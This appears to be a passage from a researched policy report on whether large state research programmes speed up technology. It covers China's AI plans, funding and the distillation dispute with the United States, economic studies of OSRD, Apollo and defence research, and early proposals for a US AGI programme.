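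Markram's promise was risky for the project but useful to everyone else because it named a result and a date. Other neuroscientists could explain early on why they thought it would fail, and the Commission could see in 2023 that it had. Nobody could say when the project had met its broader goal. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was not involved, complained that the project otherwise had no list of reasonable questions to answer and that its goal was basically "to understand the brain".

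A specific target can also distract from the reason for the spending. The MICrONS teams could plan a map of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and check whether it was complete, and Japan's engineers could measure logical inferences per second, but meeting either target did not guarantee better AI. A funder that wants better AI therefore needs a second test, such as whether an algorithm taken from the brain outperforms existing ones on an agreed task.

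John Ngai, who directs the American government's BRAIN Initiative, defends large projects that mainly gather data and build tools, especially when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. That is a reasonable argument for something like EBRAINS, but it may be less likely to persuade politicians. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the Human Brain Project, doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

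## How much of China's progress in AI is the work of the state?

The Chinese state has paid for chip factories, computing centres and research institutes, and its police forces bought from facial recognition companies and gave them data. But private companies built most of China's leading language models, largely with their own or their investors' money. There is no reliable estimate of the state's overall share, because published figures mix AI with other technology and count state-owned companies alongside private ones.

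### The plan of 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The targets below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy.

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan | More than 1 trillion yuan |
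| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | More than 400 billion yuan | More than 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan | More than 10 trillion yuan |

These figures measure the size of an industry, not what its software can do, and calling a country "world-leading" is a judgement.

The plan also had no overall budget. The State Council wanted the market to provide most of the money, under state guidance, and left companies to choose much of the technology. But the Council also praised the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", and called for one new megaproject in basic AI research alongside the AI projects that ministries were already funding. The plan is therefore better described as a strategy covering many programmes than as a single national AI programme.

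The plan placed duties on officials rather than companies. The Ministry of Science and Technology had to run an office to carry it out, and officials had to write yearly work plans, assess progress and adjust the tasks as the technology changed. No company had to reach a particular level of sales or performance. In December 2017 the industry ministry added its own plan for 2018 to 2020, which included some concrete measures of progress (DigiChina, *Translation*).

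Provinces and cities ran trials for others to copy. The science ministry also chose companies to build platforms that other firms could use, including Baidu for driverless cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. All four were already large technology companies when the ministry chose them.

China's AI industry seems to have far exceeded the 2025 target for its core. China Daily (2026) reported an estimate that the whole industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) in 2025, 40% more than the year before. Applications made up 55% of that, which leaves about 540 billion yuan for the rest of the industry.

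The estimate comes from a research institute under the industry ministry, which helps run the policy, and it may define the industry differently from the 2017 plan. Reaching the target also doesn't show that the plan caused the growth. AI businesses grew quickly in many countries after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and nobody knows how large China's AI industry would have become without the plan.

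### Did AlphaGo prompt the plan?

A common account credits AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go, with prompting the State Council's AI plan. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's top player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and the State Council issued the plan two months later. Similarly, ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* says the government renewed its main chip fund in 2019 after the country's "AlphaGo moment".

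The dates suggest that the Go matches did not start the government's work on AI. In May 2016 it published the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2016), available from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The plan was meant to carry out a State Council policy of 2015, which predates both matches. The State Council completed the 2017 plan on 8 July, six weeks after Ke Jie's last game. That plan covers subjects from farming and schools to defence, so officials almost certainly started work on it before he lost.

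The government had other reasons to act. The 2017 plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and notes that other major countries were adopting their own strategies. Chinese companies were already spending heavily on AI, and DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes driverless car projects at seemingly every mid-sized technology firm. AlphaGo may well have made AI seem more urgent to senior leaders, as Japan's announcement did for Western governments in the 1980s, but Chinese AI policy began earlier.

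### Where the money goes

China's best-known method of support is the government investment fund, which buys shares in companies and tries to attract other investors. The government can get some of its money back if the companies succeed, which it can't do with a research grant. The largest fund connected with AI is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which invests in chips.

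The table lists it alongside other published figures. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, mentions the venture fund in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The last two rows come from China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*.

| Item | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, three phases up to 2024 | 687 billion yuan | Chips of many kinds and the equipment to make them |
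| National AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan | AI infrastructure and new technology |
| National venture capital guidance fund | $138 billion | Several technologies, including AI for robots |
| Government science and technology budget, 2025 | 1.24 trillion yuan | All science and technology |
| Expected AI investment by large technology and telecoms companies, 2025 | 490 billion yuan | Mainly data centres, chips and AI development |

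Of the government funding, only the national AI fund is specifically for AI. Two ministries set it up together (Ma and Tan, 2025, *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*), and a state-backed company manages it (The Star, 2025, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*). The fund will spend its money over several years, but companies expected to invest about eight times the fund's total in 2025 alone.

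That comparison understates the state's role. The corporate total includes the three big telecoms operators, which the state controls, and provincial and city governments have their own funds and subsidies. But counting the whole Big Fund as AI spending would overstate the state's role, since cars and telephones also need chips.

The security research company Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that Chinese government funding for AI-related technologies "likely exceeds" that of American federal and state governments. The comparison is uncertain because neither country publishes a complete total. Private spending is much higher in the United States. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

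### Computing centres, laboratories and "AI Plus"

Governments in China also help companies get computing power. In 2023 the city of Beijing decided to pool capacity from several cloud providers and to create open datasets for training models. Inner Mongolia is one of eight national hubs for data centres and has attracted investment from Apple and Huawei.

In March 2023 the researcher Kou Gang complained that China's regional computing centres were largely independent, used different systems and could not share spare capacity across provinces. High prices also kept smaller firms away. The complaint appears in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*, a summary of suggestions at China's main annual political meetings. The head of iFlytek wanted a national computing platform for research institutions and start-ups. He had a business interest in this, but his request suggests that existing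 public support did not meet demand.

The state also funds laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These laboratories publish research and train people, but universities and companies do too, which makes it hard to measure how much the laboratories have contributed to China's best models.

Since August 2025 the government's main AI policy has been "AI Plus", which aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science, public services and consumer products. It sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. An official at the state planning agency also promised more investment in major AI projects (Tan and Ouyang, 2025, *AI set for greater policy support*).

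Many government bodies share responsibility for AI Plus. According to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), the policy on manufacturing came from eight national bodies, including those responsible for industry, education, internet regulation and state-owned companies. Such a policy could increase demand for AI even if the state paid for none of the AI research.

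### Police contracts and commercial software

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) measures the effect of one kind of state support, public security agencies' contracts with Chinese facial recognition companies. These contracts may give a company access to large amounts of surveillance video, which it can use to train its software. The company can then use what it develops, and sometimes the data, in products for private customers.

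The economists compared two groups of companies that had won contracts. One group worked for agencies that could collect a lot of surveillance video, and the other for agencies that could collect little. Comparing winners with companies that won no contracts would be misleading, because the police may choose better companies, and any contract brings money and prestige as well as data.

As an invented example, suppose that before their contracts, companies in both groups released four commercial programs a year. Afterwards, those with data-rich contracts released nine a year and those with data-scarce contracts released seven. The contracts' money and prestige might explain the increase of three in both groups, and the data might explain the further two in the data-rich group.

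Police agencies with many cameras could still differ from others in ways that affect their suppliers. The economists used a triple-differences method, which adds a comparison to remove the effects of such differences. They found that data-rich contracts led companies to develop "significantly and substantially" more commercial AI software than data-scarce ones did.

This is stronger evidence than a list of successful companies that received state support, because the comparison group also had government contracts. But it measures the effect of extra data, not of Chinese industrial policy as a whole. It also doesn't show how the companies would have done without any contracts, or compare the commercial benefit with the harm that surveillance may do to the people on camera.

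The result is probably weak evidence about language models such as DeepSeek's. Facial recognition needs many images of people, which the police had. Language models learn mostly from text and computer code, much of which companies can collect from the internet.

### Who paid for the leading models?

DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models caused alarm in the United States in early 2025, grew without state investment or outside venture capital. All its money had come from High-Flyer, a hedge fund set up by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026).

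In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan from outside High-Flyer, at a valuation of roughly 400 billion yuan. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Some people had expected the Big Fund to lead the investment instead. The largest other backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making AI more intelligent.

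DeepSeek's funding is unusual. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from its large internet business, while Zhipu, another leading developer, has taken money from funds owned by Chinese cities. The state has also supported these companies indirectly, especially by training researchers. Chan notes that up to half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese. In the United States and Canada, too, public money paid to train many of the people companies later hired.

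Chinese developers have had to work with less compute than their American competitors. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chan told Congress that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term. But Chinese companies trailed the best American models by only several months or somewhat longer, which he credited partly to more efficient software.

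One of their methods, also used in the United States, is the mixture of experts, which divides a model into parts and uses only some of them to process each piece of text. The model can then store a great deal of information without running all of its calculations every time. Other reasons for the small gap include smuggled chips, access to data centres abroad and training on the output of American models.

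The state's influence is much clearer in chips. Chan reports that Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, up from 10% or less before 2023, when Nvidia dominated it. Huawei accounted for about half of the Chinese suppliers' sales. Public money helped build this industry, but the export controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from it. Without the controls, many would probably have kept buying Nvidia's faster chips.

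### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another. A developer asks a powerful model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. This is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used OpenAI's models to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2024 they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on this method, called distillation, could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on whoever had the better model.

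Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing ones. In 2026 this became a dispute between governments:

- In July, American officials told Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu that some distillation might amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials called it a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no firm commitment.
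- Later that month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).
- In September, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry rejected the claims, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.
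- The commerce ministry then accused the United States of trying to protect a monopoly in computing power and data. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The two governments are partly arguing about different things. China is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, but the American companies object to how some Chinese developers obtain the answers. Chan told Congress that OpenAI and Google had documented networks of accounts that hid where the requests came from. A developer who uses false accounts for distillation can be breaking a contract.

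Distillation's contribution to Chinese models is much less certain. An American official told Reuters that the government considered it the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. All three sources were anonymous, and both sides have an interest in their answer. Chan supports the second view. He wants to stop the distillation campaigns, but argues that they can improve a model only so much and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations.

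The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models. To the extent that distillation explains China's progress in AI, some of the credit belongs to the American companies that paid to develop the original models.

### Does China have a central AGI project?

In March 2023 the computer scientist Zhu Songchun proposed that China treat AGI as its new "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme that produced the country's first nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite between the 1950s and 1970s. Zhu compared the likely influence of AGI to that of the atomic bomb and wanted the national government to plan and fund the whole effort. He made the proposal as a member of a political advisory body, which has no power to adopt it.

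Zhu also directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which would have been an obvious candidate for the money. The city of Beijing helped establish the institute in 2020 with support from the ministries of science and education. The institute works with Peking and Tsinghua universities and tries to build AI that learns by interacting with people and the physical world. In a later speech, available as CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, he argued that China should explore several routes to general AI at once rather than concentrate on language models that need huge amounts of data and compute.

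Researchers from Beijing have also taken this work to Wuhan. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that in 2022 they founded an institute there to build a large simulation of society, with the city as a test bed. The state is therefore paying for some AGI research, but that is not enough to show it has a central AGI project.

The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI is a top priority for the Chinese government. It traces the subject from the 2017 plan through local programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai to AI Plus, and cites President Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. On this view, the government sees the use of AI in industry and the pursuit of AGI as parts of the same strategy.

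The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which weakens this argument. Many of the passages quoted from AI Plus are about widely useful models and software agents, which a government might want without expecting AI to match people at nearly everything. The Jamestown Foundation also describes an "ecosystem" of state bodies and companies rather than one organisation with its own budget and deadline.

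Chan, by contrast, told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI and want to use AI to improve other industries. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that Chinese companies discuss AGI less than American ones, although the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, recommended an American AGI programme in 2024, but its *Two Loops* (2026) similarly describes China's approach as built around open models and rapid deployment.

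China's new Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, makes the strongest version of Chan's view harder to defend. It calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out that the plan lists general-purpose models separately, so AGI must now mean something more than those. But the term doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced that everything depends on it.

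Qian thinks interest in AGI comes mainly from scientists and companies. State laboratories present their AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus, and one scientist with such views briefed Xi and other leaders in April 2025. Many of these researchers believe AGI will need robots that learn by acting in the physical world. This belief suits a country with strong manufacturers and a shortage of advanced chips, which may partly explain its appeal.

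Official language is also an imperfect guide to what laboratories are doing. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system, which it called a "self-evolving closed loop", had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The developer MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian thinks both organisations are trying to achieve what Americans usually call "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself without human help, but neither used that term.

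On the public evidence, China does not have an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. It has set no date for AGI, its researchers disagree about how to build it, and its leading developers compete and get their money from different sources. A secret programme is possible, but none of these analysts has produced evidence of one.

China's effort to make advanced chips is much closer to those models, and Chan calls it "Manhattan Project-like". The aim is a supply chain that doesn't depend on foreign technology. Companies elsewhere already make such chips, so Chinese engineers know it can be done. Outsiders can check their progress by testing the chips and counting how many the factories produce. American export controls have made the task urgent. The hardest part is building the machines that print the finest circuits, which Chinese companies cannot buy from the Dutch manufacturer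 ASML. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

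## Do large public research programmes speed up a technology?

Large public research programmes can speed up a technology, but the evidence is better for money spread across many projects than for a single project with one goal. The places and fields that received American research contracts in the Second World War produced more patents for decades afterwards. Apollo put people on the Moon but seems to have done little to raise productivity in the rest of manufacturing. Economists have mostly measured patents, company research and output, so their results do not show how many years a programme saved.

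### Three kinds of success

People who call a programme a success may mean that it reached its stated target, that it advanced science or technology, or that it raised national income. A programme can do one of these without doing the others. Japan's Fifth Generation project met its technical target but did little for the economy. Strategic Computing improved speech recognition even though it missed its main target.

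A programme can also raise local income without advancing any technology. A rocket factory brings jobs and wages to a town even if its rockets fail. Economists therefore look for gains in productivity, meaning more output from the same labour and capital. They also look for spillovers, which are benefits to people who neither paid for the research nor carried it out. For example, an engineer might learn about electronics on a military contract and later use that knowledge to start a civilian company.

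### Why success stories are poor evidence

The wartime laboratory at MIT that developed radar employed many of the country's best physicists. In 1946 MIT said that five years of work there had advanced knowledge in the field by 25 years. Checking this would require knowing how radar would have developed without the laboratory, which nobody can observe.

As with the Chinese police contracts, comparing funded fields with unfunded ones is misleading, because officials tend to choose fields that already look promising. Suppose that five fields are about to double their output of patents and five others are about to increase theirs by 10%. If a government funds the first five and its money has no effect, those fields will still grow much faster than the others, and the programme will appear to have caused the difference.

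Conversely, if a government mainly helps industries that are in trouble, its programmes will look worse than they are.

Comparing countries can help a little in judging whether a programme sped up a technology. Germany's lack of progress towards a bomb suggests that the Manhattan Project brought the weapon forward by some years. But Germany was also poorer than the United States and was fighting on its own territory by the end of the war, so the comparison can't show exactly how many years.

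### Research contracts in the Second World War

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency led by Vannevar Bush. Between 1940 and 1945, OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government was paying for the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

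The two economists divided the country into "clusters", each covering one field of technology in one county. They calculated what share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 came from OSRD research. In communications technology in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home to MIT and Harvard, the share was 45.5%.

Before 1940, clusters that later received a lot of OSRD money were growing no faster than those that received little, but after the war they grew faster. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with about 20% more patents a year by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

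The long delay is striking, because the OSRD existed only during the war. Gross and Sampat tested several explanations:

- Patents that built directly on OSRD inventions did not account for the growth.
- Most of it came from companies and inventors that had not been OSRD contractors.
- Clusters that later received little government money grew about as much as those that received a lot.

They conclude that the wartime work had gathered enough skilled people, companies and laboratories in one place to attract others.

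OSRD officials may still have picked technologies that were about to grow quickly. Gross and Sampat reply that the officials chose projects to help win the war and gave little thought to later civilian demand. The similar growth before 1940 supports their argument, but it doesn't rule out that electronics would have boomed in the same places anyway.

Some of the gain also came at the expense of other places, since clusters with little OSRD funding declined after the war. To see whether the country as a whole gained, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with those in Britain and France. In the fields with the most OSRD funding, patenting rose over 50% more in the United States than in the other two countries. American invention therefore seems to have shifted towards these fields, but this does not prove that the country invented more in total.

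The whole effect came from the 5% of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s, and it was about twice as large in clusters with a leading university. Gross and Sampat doubt that the results would transfer easily to today's larger and more international research system.

These findings only weakly support the case for a programme like the Manhattan Project. The OSRD funded work on many technologies, including radar, penicillin, rockets and malaria drugs, and some of its projects failed. The patents in the study include several hundred from work on the atomic bomb, but the effect was strongest in electronics.

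### The space race

NASA presents a similar problem because it looked for companies that already had useful technology, and those companies might have grown without NASA's money. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) addresses this by using declassified CIA documents on Soviet space technology.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the CIA wrote reports on Soviet space technology. The economists Kantor and Whalley used the declassified reports to list the technologies that a space programme needed. They searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in those technologies. These industries were likely to win NASA contracts, whatever NASA thought of their commercial future. Kantor and Whalley compared the growth of these industries with that of other industries between 1947 and 1992.

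Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the favoured industries grew by about 35% to 50% relative to the others. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. The favoured industries grew without becoming much more productive. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, so companies do not seem to have needed more time to learn how to use the new technology.

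Kantor and Whalley also estimated that each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, gives the usual multiplier for government spending as 0.6 to 0.8.

The exact number should be treated with some caution, because Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft of *Moonshot* put the multiplier at about 1.6, five times as high. But the draft compared it with higher estimates for other spending, of 1.8 to 2.0, so the space race did not stimulate the economy more than ordinary government spending in either version. Neither version found local technological spillovers.

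The study covers only manufacturing in large urban counties. It would miss any benefits to airlines, weather forecasters or foreign companies, as well as the effects of NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres. The draft therefore describes its spillover estimates as probably too low.

Kantor thinks the spillovers were small because Apollo combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". On this view, Apollo sped up space technology, but the technology had limited uses elsewhere. Engineers were confident in 1961 that they needed no breakthrough, which made the Moon landing easier to plan and may also explain why other industries learned so little from it.

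Kantor and Whalley's findings on output and productivity do not directly contradict Gross and Sampat's study of the OSRD, which mainly counted patents. The OSRD also put much of its money into young fields such as microwave electronics, which turned out to have many civilian uses.

### Does public money replace private research?

A public programme might pay for research that companies would have done themselves, or hire away their scientists. Economists call both crowding out. If the supply of specialists is fixed, extra public money only raises their salaries and moves them between projects.

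The opposite is crowding in, where public spending leads companies to spend more of their own money. A government contract might pay for a laboratory that a company can also use for commercial projects. It might help a company that can't borrow enough, or produce findings that make further research more profitable for the whole industry.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested which effect is stronger. They used data on 26 industries in 26 developed countries from 1987 to 2009, and on French companies from 1980 to 2015.

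Their method uses changes in defence budgets caused by wars and elections, which have little to do with any industry's commercial prospects. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, for example, American spending on defence research rose by a third in three years. Aerospace always gets a large share of such money, and textiles get very little. If companies' own research then rises more in aerospace than in textiles, after allowing for worldwide trends in both industries, the defence money is a likely cause.

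The economists found that a 10% rise in government-funded research in an industry led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5.2% the following year. The increase was about 3.5% in the French industry data. Research spending in one country also led companies in the same industry abroad to spend more on research.

Aerospace companies may instead have spent more on research because they expected to sell more military aircraft. Moretti and colleagues found that other defence spending, such as ordinary purchases and military wages, did not have the same effect on private research. This makes the explanation less likely, though they accept that they can't completely rule it out.

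### From percentages to dollars

An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The preferred estimate from Moretti and colleagues is 0.518. For small changes, it turns into money like this:

extra private spending = 0.518 × percentage rise in public spending × current private spending

The table applies the formula to two invented industries. In both, the government starts with $2 billion of research and adds 10%.

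| | Ordinary industry | AI-like industry |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own research spending | $3 billion | $100 billion |
| Extra public spending | $200 million | $200 million |
| Predicted rise in companies' spending | 5.18% | 5.18% |
| Extra private spending | $155 million | $5.18 billion |
| Private dollars per public dollar | $0.78 | $25.90 |

The first result is plausible because it is close to an example in the study, in which $3.026 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 brought in $1.948 billion of private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar. The second is not believable, since companies that already spend $100 billion would hardly add another $5 billion because the government had spent $200 million.

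The estimate comes from industries where public money made up a larger share of research, so it is weak evidence about AI, where companies spend 50 times as much as the government. Grants can help companies that struggle to borrow, but the largest AI companies can raise money easily. If the best AI researchers and chips are scarce, a public programme might mostly raise salaries and chip prices. The international data also end in 2009, before companies were building large language models.

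Public funding could still lead companies to spend more in parts of AI where they now spend little, such as basic research with no obvious product. But it would be a mistake to use this study's figure of 0.518 to forecast the effects of a national AI programme.

Moretti and colleagues also warn that crowding in does not show that defence research is the best way to encourage innovation, because they did not compare it with other policies. They estimate that the increase in American defence research after 2001 had a small effect on the wider economy, raising annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points.

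### The return on government research as a whole

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that studies of one programme may not tell us much about public research in general. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) classified the significant changes in the research budgets of five large American agencies since the Second World War, then looked at what happened to innovation and productivity in the years that followed.

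Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in nondefence government research led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. They put the return at 140% to 210%, compared with 150% to 300% in the first version of their paper. According to a summary of that first version by ITIF (2023), an American technology policy think tank, government research accounted for about a quarter of business productivity growth.

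A return of this kind depends on two numbers. One is the elasticity of output with respect to research capital, which is the stock of knowledge built up by past spending. The other is the size of the economy relative to that stock:

return = elasticity × (output ÷ research capital)

In a hypothetical economy, annual output is $15 trillion, public research capital is $1 trillion, and the elasticity of output with respect to that capital is 0.1. A 1% increase in research capital costs $10 billion and raises output by 0.1%, or $15 billion a year, which is an annual return of 150%.

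Such a high return suggests that the United States has spent too little on nondefence research. But the figure is an average over many agencies, fields and decades, and much of the spending went on ordinary grants, so we can't infer from it whether a large programme with one target would do as well. The next $100 billion might also bring a lower return than earlier spending, especially if it all went to one field.

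Fieldhouse and Mertens found no significant effect of defence research on productivity. According to ITIF (2024), they think this is because the results often take a long time to reach the public. Their finding can be reconciled with that of Moretti and colleagues, since defence research can lead companies to do more research of their own and still have too small an effect on productivity to show up in national figures.

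### When many people must adopt the result

Even a programme that speeds up an invention may not speed up its use. *Technology policy and global warming*, by Mowery, Nelson and Martin, makes this its main argument against modelling climate research on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the lunar lander, whereas power companies, farmers, carmakers and households around the world have to adopt clean energy technologies.

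Potential users of clean technology, such as dairy farms and power stations, already have something that works. A new technology is often expensive and unreliable at first, and it improves as people use it and report problems. A central agency can't plan all of this in advance, because users' needs differ. Mowery and colleagues therefore recommend decentralised research, help for early users, and a price on carbon emissions to make clean alternatives more attractive.

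They also think public funding must be steady. Public funding for American energy research rose and fell with oil prices, which discouraged companies from investing. A crash programme would be especially vulnerable to such swings, because the sense of crisis that justifies it may not last.

Supporters of an Apollo-style programme can reply that it need not copy every feature of Apollo. It could choose the direction and pay for the difficult early research, then leave companies to compete for customers. The economist Jeffrey Sachs (2015) backed a "Global Apollo Programme" on climate change, arguing that governments can steer technology towards a public goal.

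The best evidence for this reply is Mowery and colleagues' own account of American computing. Military agencies funded much of the early research on computers and chips, and were among the first buyers, willing to pay high prices for better performance. As companies produced more, costs fell and reliability improved, and by the late 1950s civilian sales were growing.

Unlike the Manhattan Project, government support for computing came from several agencies that funded competing approaches, and no single agency was in charge of strategy. Military buyers often required a second supplier for important components, so companies had to share what they knew about production. Antitrust policy also made AT&T and IBM license key patents on fairly generous terms. These rules helped new companies enter the market, whereas a secret programme with one contractor for each part would have kept them out.

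The early internet is a similar case. American, British and French researchers all contributed to the technology for linking computers, and all three countries had publicly supported networks by the early 1970s. Mowery and colleagues attribute America's later lead partly to the size of ARPA's network and the variety of institutions connected to it. Public money helped by giving many users an early version, which they then improved.

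Sachs's side is therefore right that a government can push a technology in a chosen direction, and Mowery and colleagues are right that Apollo is a poor guide to getting a technology adopted. For AI, much depends on the intended user. A government that wants a system for its own intelligence agencies can set the requirements and buy the result, as the US government did with the atomic bomb. If it wants AI to raise productivity across the economy, businesses must also find the technology worth using.

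## Who has called for a national programme to build AGI, and does their case hold?

AI researchers, a former OpenAI employee and a congressional commission have all proposed or predicted a large American programme to build AGI. The best-known call came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in November 2024, but Congress ordered a study instead. AGI looks much closer now than it did in 2024, but the case for a programme is still weak. Companies plan to spend more on computing in one year than Apollo cost in total, nobody has shown that the first country to build AGI would keep its lead, and the commission published no evidence that China was trying to build it.

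### Early proposals

In the early 2000s few AI researchers worked on general intelligence. Two who did, Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel, asked the world's largest AI society for a workshop on it at its annual conference, but the society refused two years in a row. They then started their own conference, called "Artificial General Intelligence". The Icelandic AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson tells this story in *Laughable Madness* to show how far the field had drifted from its original goal.

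Goertzel argued in a 2006 talk that human-level AI might be ten years away if people made a serious, concentrated effort. A government that took his advice would probably have backed the wrong methods, because neural networks did not have their public breakthrough until 2012 and Google's researchers did not design the transformer until 2017.

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argued that researchers should find out when AGI would be one large project away, so that governments would start such a project neither too early nor too late. They did not call for a programme themselves.

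Levin and Maas argue that whether a huge project can succeed depends on the problem's "surface area", or how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into separate tasks, such as enriching uranium and designing the explosives. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway", and a huge project begun then a "sprint".

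They described three possibilities for AGI:

- Researchers still need some basic discoveries before a sprint could work. Levin and Maas thought this was the most likely.
- Researchers have already made the necessary discoveries and mainly need larger models, more data and more compute.
- A sprint will never help, because AGI depends on a final insight that costs almost nothing to put into practice.

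A sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would have cost about $80 billion a year in 2020, based on 0.4% of American GDP. International science projects are far cheaper. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build. Levin and Maas thought that only a few of the richest states could afford an AGI sprint.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected the American government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The project might work through private companies, as the Defense Department does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Aschenbrenner was mainly forecasting, but he also thought the government needed to be involved, partly because he doubted that start-ups could protect their models from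 Chinese spies.

### The commission's recommendation of 2024

Congress created the USCC in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The commission can only give advice. All 12 members voted for its 2024 report as a whole, which does not show how strongly each of them supported any one idea in it.

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and the commission suggested two ways to do this.

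One proposal was to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud computing and data centre companies. Congress normally approves spending a year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build something expensive for the government alone. A multiyear contract commits the government to buying for several years, so the company has a better chance of recovering its costs.

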